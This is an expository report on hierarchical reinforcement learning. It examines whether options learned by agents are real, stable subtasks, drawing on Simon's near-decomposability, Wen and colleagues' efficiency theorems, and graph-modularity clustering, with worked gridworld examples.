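# Whether the subtasks learned by hierarchical AI agents are valid and stable units

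## What are options, and what would make a learned one a real unit?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns multi-step actions and chooses among them instead of choosing every small action one at a time. A household robot might learn one multi-step action that takes it to a door and another that opens the door. Researchers hope these actions will work like subroutines in a computer program, so that the agent can learn each one once and use it in many places. But the agent finds them by trial and error rather than designing them as a programmer would, so what looks like a subroutine may be an accident of one training run. Telling the two apart is hard, partly because researchers haven't settled what to look for. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that it is still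 unclear what counts as good structure and in which problems finding it helps.

### States, actions and reward

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from reward. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

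$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees the whole state in a fully observed task but only part of it in a partially observed one. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023) explain in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that different situations can look alike when the agent sees only part of the state, so it must also keep a running estimate of which one it is in.

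The field's standard small example is FourRooms, a grid of cells with walls. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses a 13 by 13 grid with 104 free cells. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) gives the size as 11 by 11, which leaves out the outer wall, and has the same 104 free cells. The rooms form a ring, and each room shares one doorway with each of its two neighbours, so four of the free cells are doorways. The state is the cell where the agent stands. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth move adds 0.9⁹, about 0.39, to the return, and a reward on the twentieth adds about 0.14, so the shortest route gives the highest return.

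### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave multi-step actions the form that most researchers still use. They called them options. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the start set (the literature also says "initiation set"), contains the states where the agent may begin the option.
- π is the option's own policy, which picks single-step actions while the option runs.
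- β, the termination rule, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their worked example was a four-room grid with eight hand-built options, two per room, one for each doorway. The start set of a doorway option contains every cell of the room plus the room's other doorway. Moves go in the intended direction only two times in three, so the option's policy follows a shortest path to the target doorway while keeping the risk of entering the wrong one low. The option terminates with probability 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, and doorways count as outside.

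The agent's high-level policy picks an option whose start set contains the current state. The option's policy then picks a move, the environment changes state, and the option ends with probability β. If it doesn't end, its policy picks another move. When it ends, the high-level policy chooses again. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. An agent that has only primitive actions is called a flat agent.

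Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP plus any fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each choice may last a different number of steps. The standard learning rules therefore carry over with small changes. Suppose the agent starts option *o* in state *s*, and the option runs for *k* steps, collects discounted reward *r* and ends in *s′*. The agent then corrects its estimate Q of the return it can expect from that choice:

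$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\right]$$

Here α sets the size of the correction. The rule does not depend on what happened inside the option, which is why options reduce the computation needed. Sutton and colleagues showed this with value iteration, a planning method in which the agent has a model of the grid and repeatedly sweeps through it, recomputing each cell's value from the values of the cells reachable from it. They put the goal in a doorway. With single moves, correct values spread outward by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had none after two sweeps. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. The experiment is a fair measure of how much good options help, but it cannot show that an agent would find them, since the experimenters supplied both the options and exact models of their effects.

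Finding options is called option discovery. Most discovery methods amount to choosing subgoals, as *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) notes, because ordinary training can supply the policy and the start set once there is a rule for when a subtask is complete. The families of methods in the overview by Klissarov and colleagues differ mainly in where the subgoals come from. Bottleneck methods treat states as nodes in a graph and look for narrow passages, for instance by counting how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. Clustering methods divide the same graph into densely linked groups and train options that lead from one group to another. Diversity methods train a set of options together with a classifier that guesses which option is running from the states the agent visits, and they reward options that are easy to identify. The option-critic (2017) trains option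 policies and termination rules directly on the task's reward. Other methods extract options from recorded behaviour, and the newest use a foundation model, such as a large language model, to judge progress or to write the reward for a subtask as code. Option discovery is still difficult at scale. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), no earlier method had handled exploration, generalisation and credit assignment (working out which choices earned the reward) together when the input was high-dimensional. The paper claims that its own agent, Wayfarer, does so.

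All of these methods produce options whether or not the task has parts. In the FourRooms experiments of *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), each agent had four options because the experimenters chose that number. The same setting would also produce four options in a one-room grid.

### Why a high return proves little

In a fully observed task, an agent's performance is almost useless as evidence about its options, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only single-step actions. In FourRooms, for example, any option an agent runs produces a series of single moves, and in each cell at least one move is best. A flat agent that has learned the best move for every cell will therefore do at least as well as any hierarchical agent. Options cannot raise the best achievable value, and an agent that has options but no single moves may have a lower one. Formally, if V\* is the best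 achievable value with single moves and V\*_O is the best achievable with a restricted option set O, then V\*_O(s) ≤ V\*(s) in every state.

Two agents can walk the same shortest route to the goal using different options. One uses doorway options, and the other uses options that stop after seven steps, wherever it is. Their returns are equal, so the return alone cannot show which agent's options match the rooms. The reward also gives a learning agent no reason to keep its options long. Klissarov and colleagues report that the option-critic's inventors blamed this for option collapse, in which options shrink to single steps or one option takes over the whole task.

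The argument is somewhat weaker when the agent cannot see the full state. An option that is already running carries information about the past. Sutton and colleagues mention that an agent may take different actions in the same intermediate state, depending on whether it is following an option to pick up an object or one to put it down. This information can help the agent outperform a flat policy that reacts only to the current observation. But a flat agent with a memory could do the same, so the advantage may come from memory and have little to do with subtasks.

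The main benefit of options, if they have one, is faster learning. Klissarov and colleagues describe the usual trade-off as losing some final performance to learn from less data, and they warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. Faster learning is better evidence than a high final score that the learned subtasks are real units, but it is still ambiguous. Even without real subtasks, an agent that commits to almost any direction for several steps will explore more of its environment than one that reconsiders at every step.

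An option can last a long time because the agent is wandering, so duration needs care as a sign that an option is a real unit. Some researchers look at it because an option that ends at once is not much of a unit. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* compared five variants of the option-critic in FourRooms, training each for 5,000 episodes and testing it on 100 random episodes per seed (the random starting point of a training run). One of the rivals to the paper's own method produced much longer-lasting options than the other variants, and its agents also took substantially longer routes. The paper has its own method to recommend, but the point about duration holds regardless of which method did best.

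### Five tests

Evidence about the options themselves must come from something other than the score. In the rest of this report, an option is valid if it matches a real part of the task and helps the agent complete that part. It is stable if it persists when the training stage, seed or task changes. The first three tests below concern validity, and the last two concern stability.

1. The environment divides where the option ends. In FourRooms the only way from one room to another is through a doorway, and blocking any two of the four doorways cuts the grid in half. Blocking two cells in the middle of a room does nothing of the kind. Systems with many interactions inside their parts and few between them are near-decomposable, and a boundary between such parts is a good place for an option to stop.

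2. The agent can solve the subtask without knowing what it will do afterwards. "Reach the east doorway" passes. All routes end in the same cell, so the quickest one is best whatever comes next. "Leave the room" fails, because the room has two doorways and the right one depends on where the goal is. A subtask that passes is context-independent.

3. The option contributes causally to success. If an experimenter deletes the option, or swaps its policy for another, the agent should do worse. An option can look perfectly sensible on a map of the grid and still fail, either because the high-level policy never picks it or because single moves make good its loss.

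4. The subtask recurs. It should still be there later in training, and it should turn up again in runs from other seeds. A single run can say nothing about the second half of this. *When Do Options Help?* used 350 seeds for each setting of its basic FourRooms experiments, a number that a small grid makes affordable.

5. The option helps on tasks that the agent did not train on. Much depends on which tasks. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried options learned on other tasks in new environments of different sizes. With two rooms the options brought no improvement at all. With five rooms, only one kind of agent earned a positive return on average, and it was one that had learned options; the agent without options struggled.

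An option can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The doorway options of Sutton and colleagues stop exactly where the grid divides, and each can be solved without reference to what follows, but the set fails the fifth test when the new task puts the goal in the middle of a room. An agent that plans with the eight doorway options alone can never fully solve this task, because every option ends at a doorway. When Sutton and colleagues let such an agent learn by experience, the best it could do was run back and forth between doorways until a slip landed it on the goal. When the agent could also use its four single moves, planning closely approximated the right values everywhere by the fourth sweep. With single moves alone, planning would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal by then. A result on a new task therefore always depends on both the option and the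 other choices available to the agent.

By contrast, an agent trained with the goal always in the same cell in the middle of a room may learn an option that walks to that cell. The option could appear under every seed, and the agent's success could depend on it. But that cell doesn't mark a division in the grid, and the option stops being useful when the goal moves.

### What depends on the answer

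Unstable options disrupt planning first. The proof that an agent can treat an option as one long action assumes a fixed set of options. If an option's policy drifts during training, a model of where the option ends and how much reward it earns becomes outdated, and plans built on that model fail. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same problem in learning, where old data about a high-level choice no longer shows what that choice would do once the low-level policy has changed.

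An agent makes up for the effort of discovering an option mainly by reusing it, so an option that serves only the task it came from is usually not worth discovering. Even a good option can be too rigid. In an example from the overview, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors meets a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. The skill may fail where a more flexible low-level policy would have succeeded.

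People may also want to use an agent's subtasks to understand its behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that a person could follow a robot far more easily through steps such as "reach the stairs" than through the forces at its joints, and could correct it at that level. This works only if the option helps cause the robot's behaviour, because correcting the option changes nothing if the robot would take the same route without it.

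## When does a task divide into nearly independent parts?

Near-decomposability, the property behind the first of the five tests, is an idea decades older than options. The social scientist Herbert Simon explained it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with the example of a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles hold back very little heat. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then several hours later the cubicles within each room will have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

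Simon stated that in a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through some aggregate of their state in the long run. In the building, that aggregate is a room's average temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole system.

The mathematical version uses a table with one coefficient for each pair of cubicles, giving the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large coefficients form square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some limit ε. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that a system with such a table behaves like the sum of two simpler systems,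 one a set of parts with no links between them and the other with a single variable for each part.

Whether a system divides, and into what parts, depends on ε, the strength below which a link may be ignored. In Simon's chemical example, covalent bonds have strengths of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. If ε is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the parts of a substance are its molecules. If ε is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds count as one part. Simon accepted that for a small ε only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems divide into nearly independent parts, though he thought such systems were common in nature.

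### Two rooms with two states each

A very small example shows both propositions at work. It uses a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. An MDP turns into a Markov chain once the agent follows a fixed policy. Let states 1 and 2 form the left room and states 3 and 4 the right room. At each step a walker changes room with probability *e*, and it is equally likely to land on either state of the room it ends up in. The transition probabilities are

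$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}\\[2pt]\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}\\[2pt]\frac{e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}\\[2pt]\frac{e}{2}&\frac{e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}&\frac{1-e}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, 1 − 2*e*, 0 and 0. Each one gives the fraction of some pattern that survives a single step. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the even spread over all four states, which never changes. The two zeros belong to differences between states in the same room, which vanish after one step. The remaining eigenvalue, 1 − 2*e*, belongs to the difference between the rooms. After *n* steps, the walker is in the room where it started with probability

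$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.02, the eigenvalue is 0.96. The difference in probability between the rooms takes about 25 steps to shrink to 36 per cent of its original size, and the walker is then still in its starting room with probability 0.68. Each room settles in one step but the two rooms together take dozens, just as the cubicles settle in hours and the building in days. With *e* = 0.4, the eigenvalue is 0.2. The walker is in its starting room with probability 0.6 after one step and 0.52 after two, so the rooms mix almost as fast as the states inside them. According to *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon's result requires one significant eigenvalue for each part. The chain has two rooms, and it has two eigenvalues close to 1 when *e* = 0.02 but only one when *e* = 0.4.

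This chain is also exactly lumpable. A chain is lumpable for a given grouping if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. One can then follow only the groups, without error. Lumpability is the limiting case of Simon's long-run proposition, in which the aggregate is a perfect summary from the first step. It does not imply the short-run proposition. Every state in the example leads to the other room with probability *e*, so the chain is lumpable even at *e* = 0.4, which is too high for either room to settle on its own.

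Real rooms are rarely lumpable, because only the cells beside a door lead out. Suppose state 2 leads through the door to state 3 with probability 0.04, and state 3 leads back with the same probability. States 1 and 4 now never lead out. A walker that doesn't use the door still picks either state of its room with equal probability. The average chance of leaving across a room's two states is 0.02, as before, so a summary that tracks only the room predicts an eigenvalue of 0.96. The true value is 0.961. The summary works because the walker switches between the two states many times before it leaves. If the door probability rises to 0.8, the average is 0.4 again and the summary predicts 0.2, but the largest eigenvalue below 1 is now 0.54. The walker often leaves before its position has evened out, so predicting its moves requires knowing which state it is in. A system is nearly decomposable when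 such a summary has a small error.

### The same rooms under another policy

FourRooms has almost the same numbers as the example. Without the doorways, its rooms have 25 cells each on average. If an agent picks among its four moves at random and is equally likely to be in any cell of a 25-cell room, the chance that its next move takes it into one of the room's two doorways is 2 × 1/25 × 1/4, or 0.02. It will spend more than 50 steps in the room on average. In a room of five by five cells, the slowest-fading trace of its starting position shrinks to 37 per cent in about ten steps. Where the agent started in the room therefore stops mattering much well before it leaves, so the rooms are nearly independent parts.

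An agent that heads straight for a door leaves the same room in at most nine moves if its moves never fail, so it has no time to settle. Its current cell is enough to predict the exact step on which it will leave, while the room alone gives only a rough estimate. Both of Simon's propositions fail for this agent, although the room's layout is unchanged. An agent whose goal is inside the room may never leave.

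The division therefore depends on both the environment and the agent's behaviour. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha found a similar dependence in dynamical systems without agents. Their method detected modules even in lattices with the same coupling everywhere, and these modules depended on the initial state, the parameters and the type of disturbance. In reinforcement learning, an agent that has learned good doorway options spends less time in each room, so the data it collects show less of the separation that made those options worth learning. An algorithm that clusters states by how often the agent moved between them can therefore give different clusters before and after training, even in the same grid.

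A region's exits, the states from which some possible action leads out of it, do not depend on the agent's policy. Identifying them is therefore a safer way to apply the first of the five tests than measuring how long an agent stays in the region. The exits still do not show how much one region matters to another.

### Strong dependence through a narrow door

Watson and Pollack argue in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that even when few links connect two parts of a system, a small change in one may strongly affect the other. Near-decomposability therefore doesn't imply that the parts hardly matter to each other. In FourRooms, for example, the rooms connect only at doorways, yet moving the goal can reverse the best move in most cells of a room.

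Watson and Pollack develop the point from another of Simon's examples, a combination lock with ten dials of 100 positions each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a thief would have to try half of them on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief needs only about 500 tries, because he can solve each dial separately. But when the dials are completely independent, adding a higher level doesn't make the problem any easier. Suppose a bigger lock has ten groups of ten such dials and makes a louder click when a whole group is right. The louder click saves no tries, because the thief can already find every position from the individual clicks.

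They then change the lock so that each dial clicks at *n* positions, only one of which is correct. The thief can no longer solve each dial separately, but has only *n*¹⁰ combinations to try. With *n* = 2, that is 1,024 combinations instead of 100 billion billion.

Their general measure counts configurations. Let C be the number of configurations that a part can have, and let C′ be the number that are best for at least one state of everything else. If C′ = 1, the same configuration is always best, and the part is separable. If C′ = C, any configuration might turn out to be best, and knowing the part alone helps with nothing. Watson and Pollack use the term modular interdependency for the cases in between:

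$$1 < C' < C$$

In their worked example, four genes form two pairs, with stronger links within each pair than between them. Each gene can be high or low and tends to copy the genes that regulate it. A pair therefore has four possible configurations (C = 4), but only "both high" and "both low" can be the most stable (C′ = 2). Which of these two is most stable depends on the other pair, so the pairs are real parts that still depend on each other.

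The measure can be applied to a room of 25 cells by treating the agent's policy inside the room as the configuration. With four actions in each cell, there are 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the room contains no reward, the rest of the task affects which policy is best only through the value of leaving by each door. Nearly all the policies are useless whatever those values are, because they send the agent into walls, in circles or on detours. If equally short routes count as one, the useful policies are "go to the east door", "go to the north door" and a few mixtures in which each cell uses whichever door is better from there. The agent doesn't need to store the mixtures, because its high-level policy can pick a door based on the cell where the agent starts, so it needs only about one policy per exit.

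A room can therefore be a real part of the task even though its best policy depends heavily on what is outside it. The agent can learn "reach the east door" once and keep it. Only the choice of door needs information from outside the room, and an option that builds in that choice has to be relearned if the goal moves and a different door becomes best.

Watson and Pollack also studied how hard such systems are for evolution to improve. Search by random mutation takes time exponential in the size of the system, because it gets stuck at configurations that no small change improves. Processes that exchange whole well-adapted parts, such as sexual recombination, can succeed in polynomial time under certain conditions. This result does not directly imply that an agent needs options. In an MDP, any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing the action in a single state, so an agent with accurate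 values doesn't get stuck in this way, though options may still make its search faster.

### What few exits and repeated parts save

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) turned these intuitions into theorems in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide an MDP's states into groups. Each group, together with its exit states, forms a smaller problem called a subMDP. An exit state is any state outside the group that some action can reach from inside it in one step, so exit states do not depend on the policy. Two subMDPs are equivalent if their states can be matched one to one so that transition probabilities and rewards are the same.

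Three numbers describe a division. M is the number of states in the largest subMDP, including its exit states. K is the number of subMDPs, counting equivalent ones once. |E| is the number of exit states in the whole problem.

The learning theorem concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses over *T* episodes compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Wen and colleagues analysed an algorithm called posterior sampling. Before each episode the agent draws a model of the environment at random from those that fit its experience, with likelier models having a better chance, and then follows the best policy for that model. For an MDP with |S| states, |A| actions and an expected episode length of at most *H*, an earlier bound on the regret of a flat agent was

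$$\tilde O\left(H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. An agent that knows the division, and knows which parts are equivalent, has the bound

$$\tilde O\left(H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K\,|A|\,T}\right)$$

In effect, M√K replaces |S|. Part of the reduction comes from having fewer distinct states to learn about, because what the agent learns in one room also applies to every room like it. The rest comes from the fact that an action inside a room can lead to at most M states.

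The planning theorem describes a procedure in two stages. The agent first computes a few options for each kind of subMDP. Each option is the best policy for one exit profile, which is a list of the values of leaving by each exit. The agent then plans over the exit states alone, using the options as actions. If X is the largest number of exit profiles for any kind of subMDP, the computation grows as X(M²K|A| + |E|²)M, compared with |S|²|A|M for ordinary value iteration on the whole problem.

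As a numerical example of these formulas, suppose an agent has four actions on a floor of 2,500 cells. The floor is divided into 100 squares of five by five cells, and its edges wrap round so that every square has four neighbours. The example leaves the goal aside, and the agent computes one option per exit.

| Layout | M | K | Exit states in total | M√K, in place of 2,500 | Planning cost compared with a flat agent |
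|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rooms, one opening in each wall | 29 | 1 | 400 | 29 | about 1/38 |
| Rooms of the same shape, all different inside | 29 | 100 | 400 | 290 | about 1/13 |
| No walls, the same squares drawn on an open floor | 45 | 1 | 1,600 | 45 | about 2 |

The open floor has no parts in any ordinary sense, but its learning bound is almost as good as that of the identical rooms because its squares repeat. A good learning bound therefore doesn't show that a division is real. The layouts do differ in how much computation planning takes. Each open square has 20 exits, and with that many options and exit states, the hierarchical method takes about twice as much computation as planning without it. These figures compare formulas that leave out constants, and the regret figures are upper bounds, so a real agent might gain more or less.

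Having few exits also reduces the number of exit profiles, or assignments of values to exits, that a planner must consider. In general, an agent may need many profiles to cover the situations it could meet. If it tries values up to *H* in steps of ε for each exit, the number of profiles grows as (*H*/ε) to the power of the number of exits. With *H* = 20 and ε = 1, two exits need about 400 profiles and four need about 160,000. But Wen and colleagues prove that one option per exit is enough, with no loss in performance, when exits are deterministic, meaning that the starting state and the policy together determine which exit the agent will reach. Any good route through the room then ends at one known exit, and the option for that exit does at least as well.

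FourRooms meets this condition when moves are reliable. The original version by Sutton and colleagues does not meet it, because one move in three goes in an unintended direction and an agent heading for the east door may slip through the north door instead. A policy that accounts for the value of both doors can then do better than either option that aims for only one door.

The same framework explains why the eight doorway options failed when the goal was in the middle of a room. Wen and colleagues divide only the non-terminal states into groups, so a goal that ends the episode counts as an exit from the room that contains it. That room therefore has three exits, the two doorways and the goal, but Sutton and colleagues supplied options only for the doorways.

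These theorems show what an agent gains from a good division it already has, but not how to find one. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. One referee objected that agents generally don't receive their subproblems in advance. Others noted that the parts must repeat exactly and that the paper has no experiments. One also thought the planning analysis relied on a strong assumption, that an agent following the best policy can never return to a state it has left. A single slip back into the previous cell breaks this condition. Wen and colleagues say that they made the assumption to simplify the presentation and could relax it. They also expect most of their results to extend to parts that are similar but not identical, though they had not yet proved this.

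### Tasks that may not divide

Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because, he argued, only complex systems that grow out of stable smaller ones have time to evolve. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses little at each interruption, while the other has to start the watch again. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

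The argument is weaker for the tasks of a learning agent, because a game or a factory job did not have to grow from stable parts, although people may have designed it that way. Watson and Pollack add that both watchmakers already know how to assemble a watch, so the parable does not cover the difficulty of searching for a way to do it. An agent discovering options has to carry out such a search.

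Some systems may not divide at all. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) report Schierwagen's argument that the brain is such a system, because much of the difficulty remains in how its components affect one another. They also discuss experiments by Levine and colleagues, in which a robot controller improved when a single network learned the whole path from camera to motors without strict boundaries between subproblems. Many readers took this as evidence against dividing such problems, but Sünderhauf and colleagues consider that conclusion premature. The improvement might come from overfitting, or the original division might have been a poor one. Even a correct division could also rule out some of the best solutions, just as an agent restricted to options can miss the best policy.

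They reply, without proof, that a best division probably exists for any given combination of task, agent and environment, even if the interfaces between its parts are not simple. Allowing complicated interfaces concedes a good deal, because such a division may help an agent solve one task but isn't near-decomposable. Its parts have many exits or depend on each other in detail, and in either case the planning savings disappear. The claim that the best division depends on the agent is easier to defend, since the same rooms already divide differently for the random walker and the agent heading for the door.

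Simon saw a problem with the evidence for his view. He wrote that if some important systems are complex but not hierarchical, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because following all the interactions would exceed their memory and powers of calculation. The systems that people describe as having parts would then be a biased sample. The same bias could affect research on options, where the standard test environment is already divided into four rooms.

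## Does clustering the state graph find real subtasks?

Wen and colleagues assume that the agent already has a good division of its task. One way to find such a division is to cluster the graph of states, which links two states if an action can take the agent from one to the other. In FourRooms, neighbouring cells are linked, and the rooms are groups of nodes with many links inside and few between. An algorithm from network science can look for such groups without any information about rooms or doorways, so clustering is the most direct way to apply the first of the five tests. The quality of the results is limited by the rule the algorithm uses to compare divisions.

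### Scoring a division

The usual rule is to choose the division with the highest graph modularity, or Q. This is the share of links inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. The chance term assumes that every node keeps its number of links but that each link runs to a random partner. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the score as

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

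Here *L* is the number of links in the network, *l_s* is the number inside cluster *s*, and *d_s* is the sum of the link counts of the nodes in that cluster.

Take two triangles with one link between them, seven links in all. Each triangle has three links inside. Two of its nodes have two links each and the third has three, so *d_s* = 7. If each triangle is a cluster, then

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=0.857-0.5=0.357$$

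Putting all six nodes in one cluster gives a Q of 0. Moving one end of the connecting link into the other triangle's cluster gives 0.122. So the division most people would draw scores highest. According to Fortunato and Barthélemy, a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real clusters.

### From clusters to options

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, turn such clusters into a complete set of options. Finding the division with the highest Q is impractical for large graphs, so they use a fast approximation called the Louvain algorithm. Their procedure has four steps.

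1. The algorithm starts with every state in its own cluster. It moves states one at a time into neighbouring clusters for as long as a move raises the score.
2. It then treats each cluster as a single node of a smaller graph and repeats the first step there. Each round gives a coarser division, and the algorithm stops when the score no longer rises.
3. Evans and Şimşek keep every division as a level of the hierarchy, except those with fewer than four states per cluster on average. Options between such small clusters would often last only one or two steps.
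4. For each cluster and each neighbour that the agent can reach from it, they make an option. Its start set is the whole first cluster, its policy takes an efficient route, and it ends on entering the second cluster. Options on the lowest level use single moves, and those on higher levels call options from the level below.

Most other methods require the experimenter to choose the number of levels. This method derives the number from the graph, but the experimenter still sets a resolution parameter ρ, which multiplies the second term of Q. Lower values of ρ favour larger clusters. Evans and Şimşek used ρ = 0.05.

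The method was tested in six small domains: four gridworlds (Rooms, Grid, Maze and Office), a taxi task in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Many of the clusters make sense. On the third of four levels in Rooms, each room is a cluster. The two levels below divide the rooms into smaller pieces, and the level above joins two rooms. In Towers of Hanoi, moving between the three largest clusters means moving the largest disc to another pole, and moving between clusters at lower levels means moving smaller discs.

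The comparison included a flat agent and agents with five other sets of options. Three sets came from earlier clustering methods that also use graph modularity but produce only one level. Another set led to bottleneck states, and the last consisted of eigenoptions, which come from the eigenvectors of the graph. All agents could also use single moves. Over 40 runs per domain, the agent with the full Louvain hierarchy learned clearly faster than the others in every domain except Towers of Hanoi. Its lead was large in a two-floor office with 2,537 states, where some of the other agents, including the one with eigenoptions, learned nothing. One of the single-level methods, by Xu, Yang and Li, also uses the Louvain algorithm but makes options only from the coarsest division. Its slower learning suggests that the finer levels help.

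These curves don't include the work of discovering the subtasks, because Evans and Şimşek gave the algorithm the complete graph and trained the option policies beforehand. In a separate test in Rooms, agents that built the graph as they explored learned only slightly more slowly than the fully informed agent, but Rooms is one of the easier domains.

The results also don't show that agents learned faster because they found real subtasks. Towers of Hanoi has the neatest nested clusters, yet none of the hierarchical agents did much better there than the flat one. In Rooms, an agent with only the lowest level of options beat the flat agent, even though the borders of those clusters run through the middle of rooms. The experiments lacked a control agent whose options move between equally large regions with randomly drawn borders.

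### Bottlenecks, eigenoptions and metastable regions

Bottleneck methods use the same graph but choose narrow passages, such as doorways, as subgoals. They find largely the same important boundaries as clustering. Evans and Şimşek found that every Louvain option in Towers of Hanoi passes through a bottleneck state. Inside a room, however, clustering produces options and bottleneck methods usually do not.

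Eigenoptions use the graph Laplacian, the matrix D − A, where A records which states have links and D holds each state's number of links. As *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) explains, each eigenvector **e** of this matrix assigns a number to every state, and the option's policy learns from the reward

$$r_{\mathbf e}(s,s')=\mathbf e(s')-\mathbf e(s)$$

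The agent therefore moves towards the states with the highest numbers. For the two triangles, the first useful eigenvector gives the nodes of one triangle the values −1, −1 and −0.56, and those of the other 0.56, 1 and 1. The link connects the nodes at −0.56 and 0.56. An agent that starts at −1 gains 0.44 for moving to the link, 1.12 for crossing it and 0.44 for moving on to a node at 1. The option crosses the boundary without stopping and ends as far beyond it as possible. This is useful for exploration, but the option fails the first test because it doesn't end where the environment divides.

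Metastable-region methods look for regions where the random walker of the previous section settles long before it leaves. The best-known algorithm, PCCA+, comes from research on the stable shapes of molecules. It uses the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to 1 to give each state a degree of membership in every region, so a cell beside a doorway can belong partly to both rooms. An option then leads towards states with higher membership in a neighbouring region. This approach is close to Simon's criterion, but the regions depend on how the walker moves. The graph of Evans and Şimşek avoids that dependence by including every possible transition with equal weight, but a one-in-a-thousand slip then counts as much as a reliable move.

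### High scores without any parts

A network can have high modularity (Q) without having real clusters. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so there are no real clusters by construction. With 200 nodes and a 0.02 chance of a link between each pair, a random division into seven groups would have about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one can typically find seven groups with about 36 links inside each, which gives a Q of about 0.49, above the usual threshold for real clusters.

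Grids score even higher, because a cell's neighbours lie close to one another. The table compares three networks of 100 nodes. The random graph's score comes from a formula by Guimerà and colleagues, and the others follow from the definition of Q. The last network is a simplified FourRooms. Its four rooms, each five by five cells, form a ring, with one link in place of each doorway.

| Network | Division | Q |
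|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 3.6 links per node on average | the best available | about 0.54 |
| Open grid of 10 by 10 cells | four quarters | 0.64 |
| The same open grid | six rectangles | 0.66 |
| Four rooms in a ring | the four rooms | 0.73 |

The walls add only 0.07 to the best score listed for the open grid. The grid's size affects the score more. By another formula from the same paper, an open grid of a million cells would score about 0.98. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) likewise warns against comparing scores between networks of different sizes.

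Guimerà and colleagues recommend comparing every score with that of a random graph. This test is too easy for spatial tasks, because even an open grid with no walls would score higher than a random graph. A fairer comparison is with the same space without its walls.

### Many divisions with almost the same score

Even when a network has real clusters, the best division may be hard to distinguish from other divisions. Good and colleagues show that in a network of *k* equally large clusters with few links between them, merging two clusters lowers the modularity score Q by at most 2/*k*², or 0.005 for 20 clusters. There are at least 2^(*k*−1) ways to combine neighbouring clusters, or 524,288 for *k* = 20, and a great many of them score close to the best. The problem gets worse as the number of real clusters grows.

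These rival divisions can differ in important ways. Good and colleagues sampled about 1,200 divisions of a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network. Almost half of the disagreement among the high-scoring divisions was about which nodes belonged to the two largest clusters. Rerunning the Louvain algorithm shows only part of this variation. On one simple measure of cluster density, its divisions varied less than half as much as those from a broader search.

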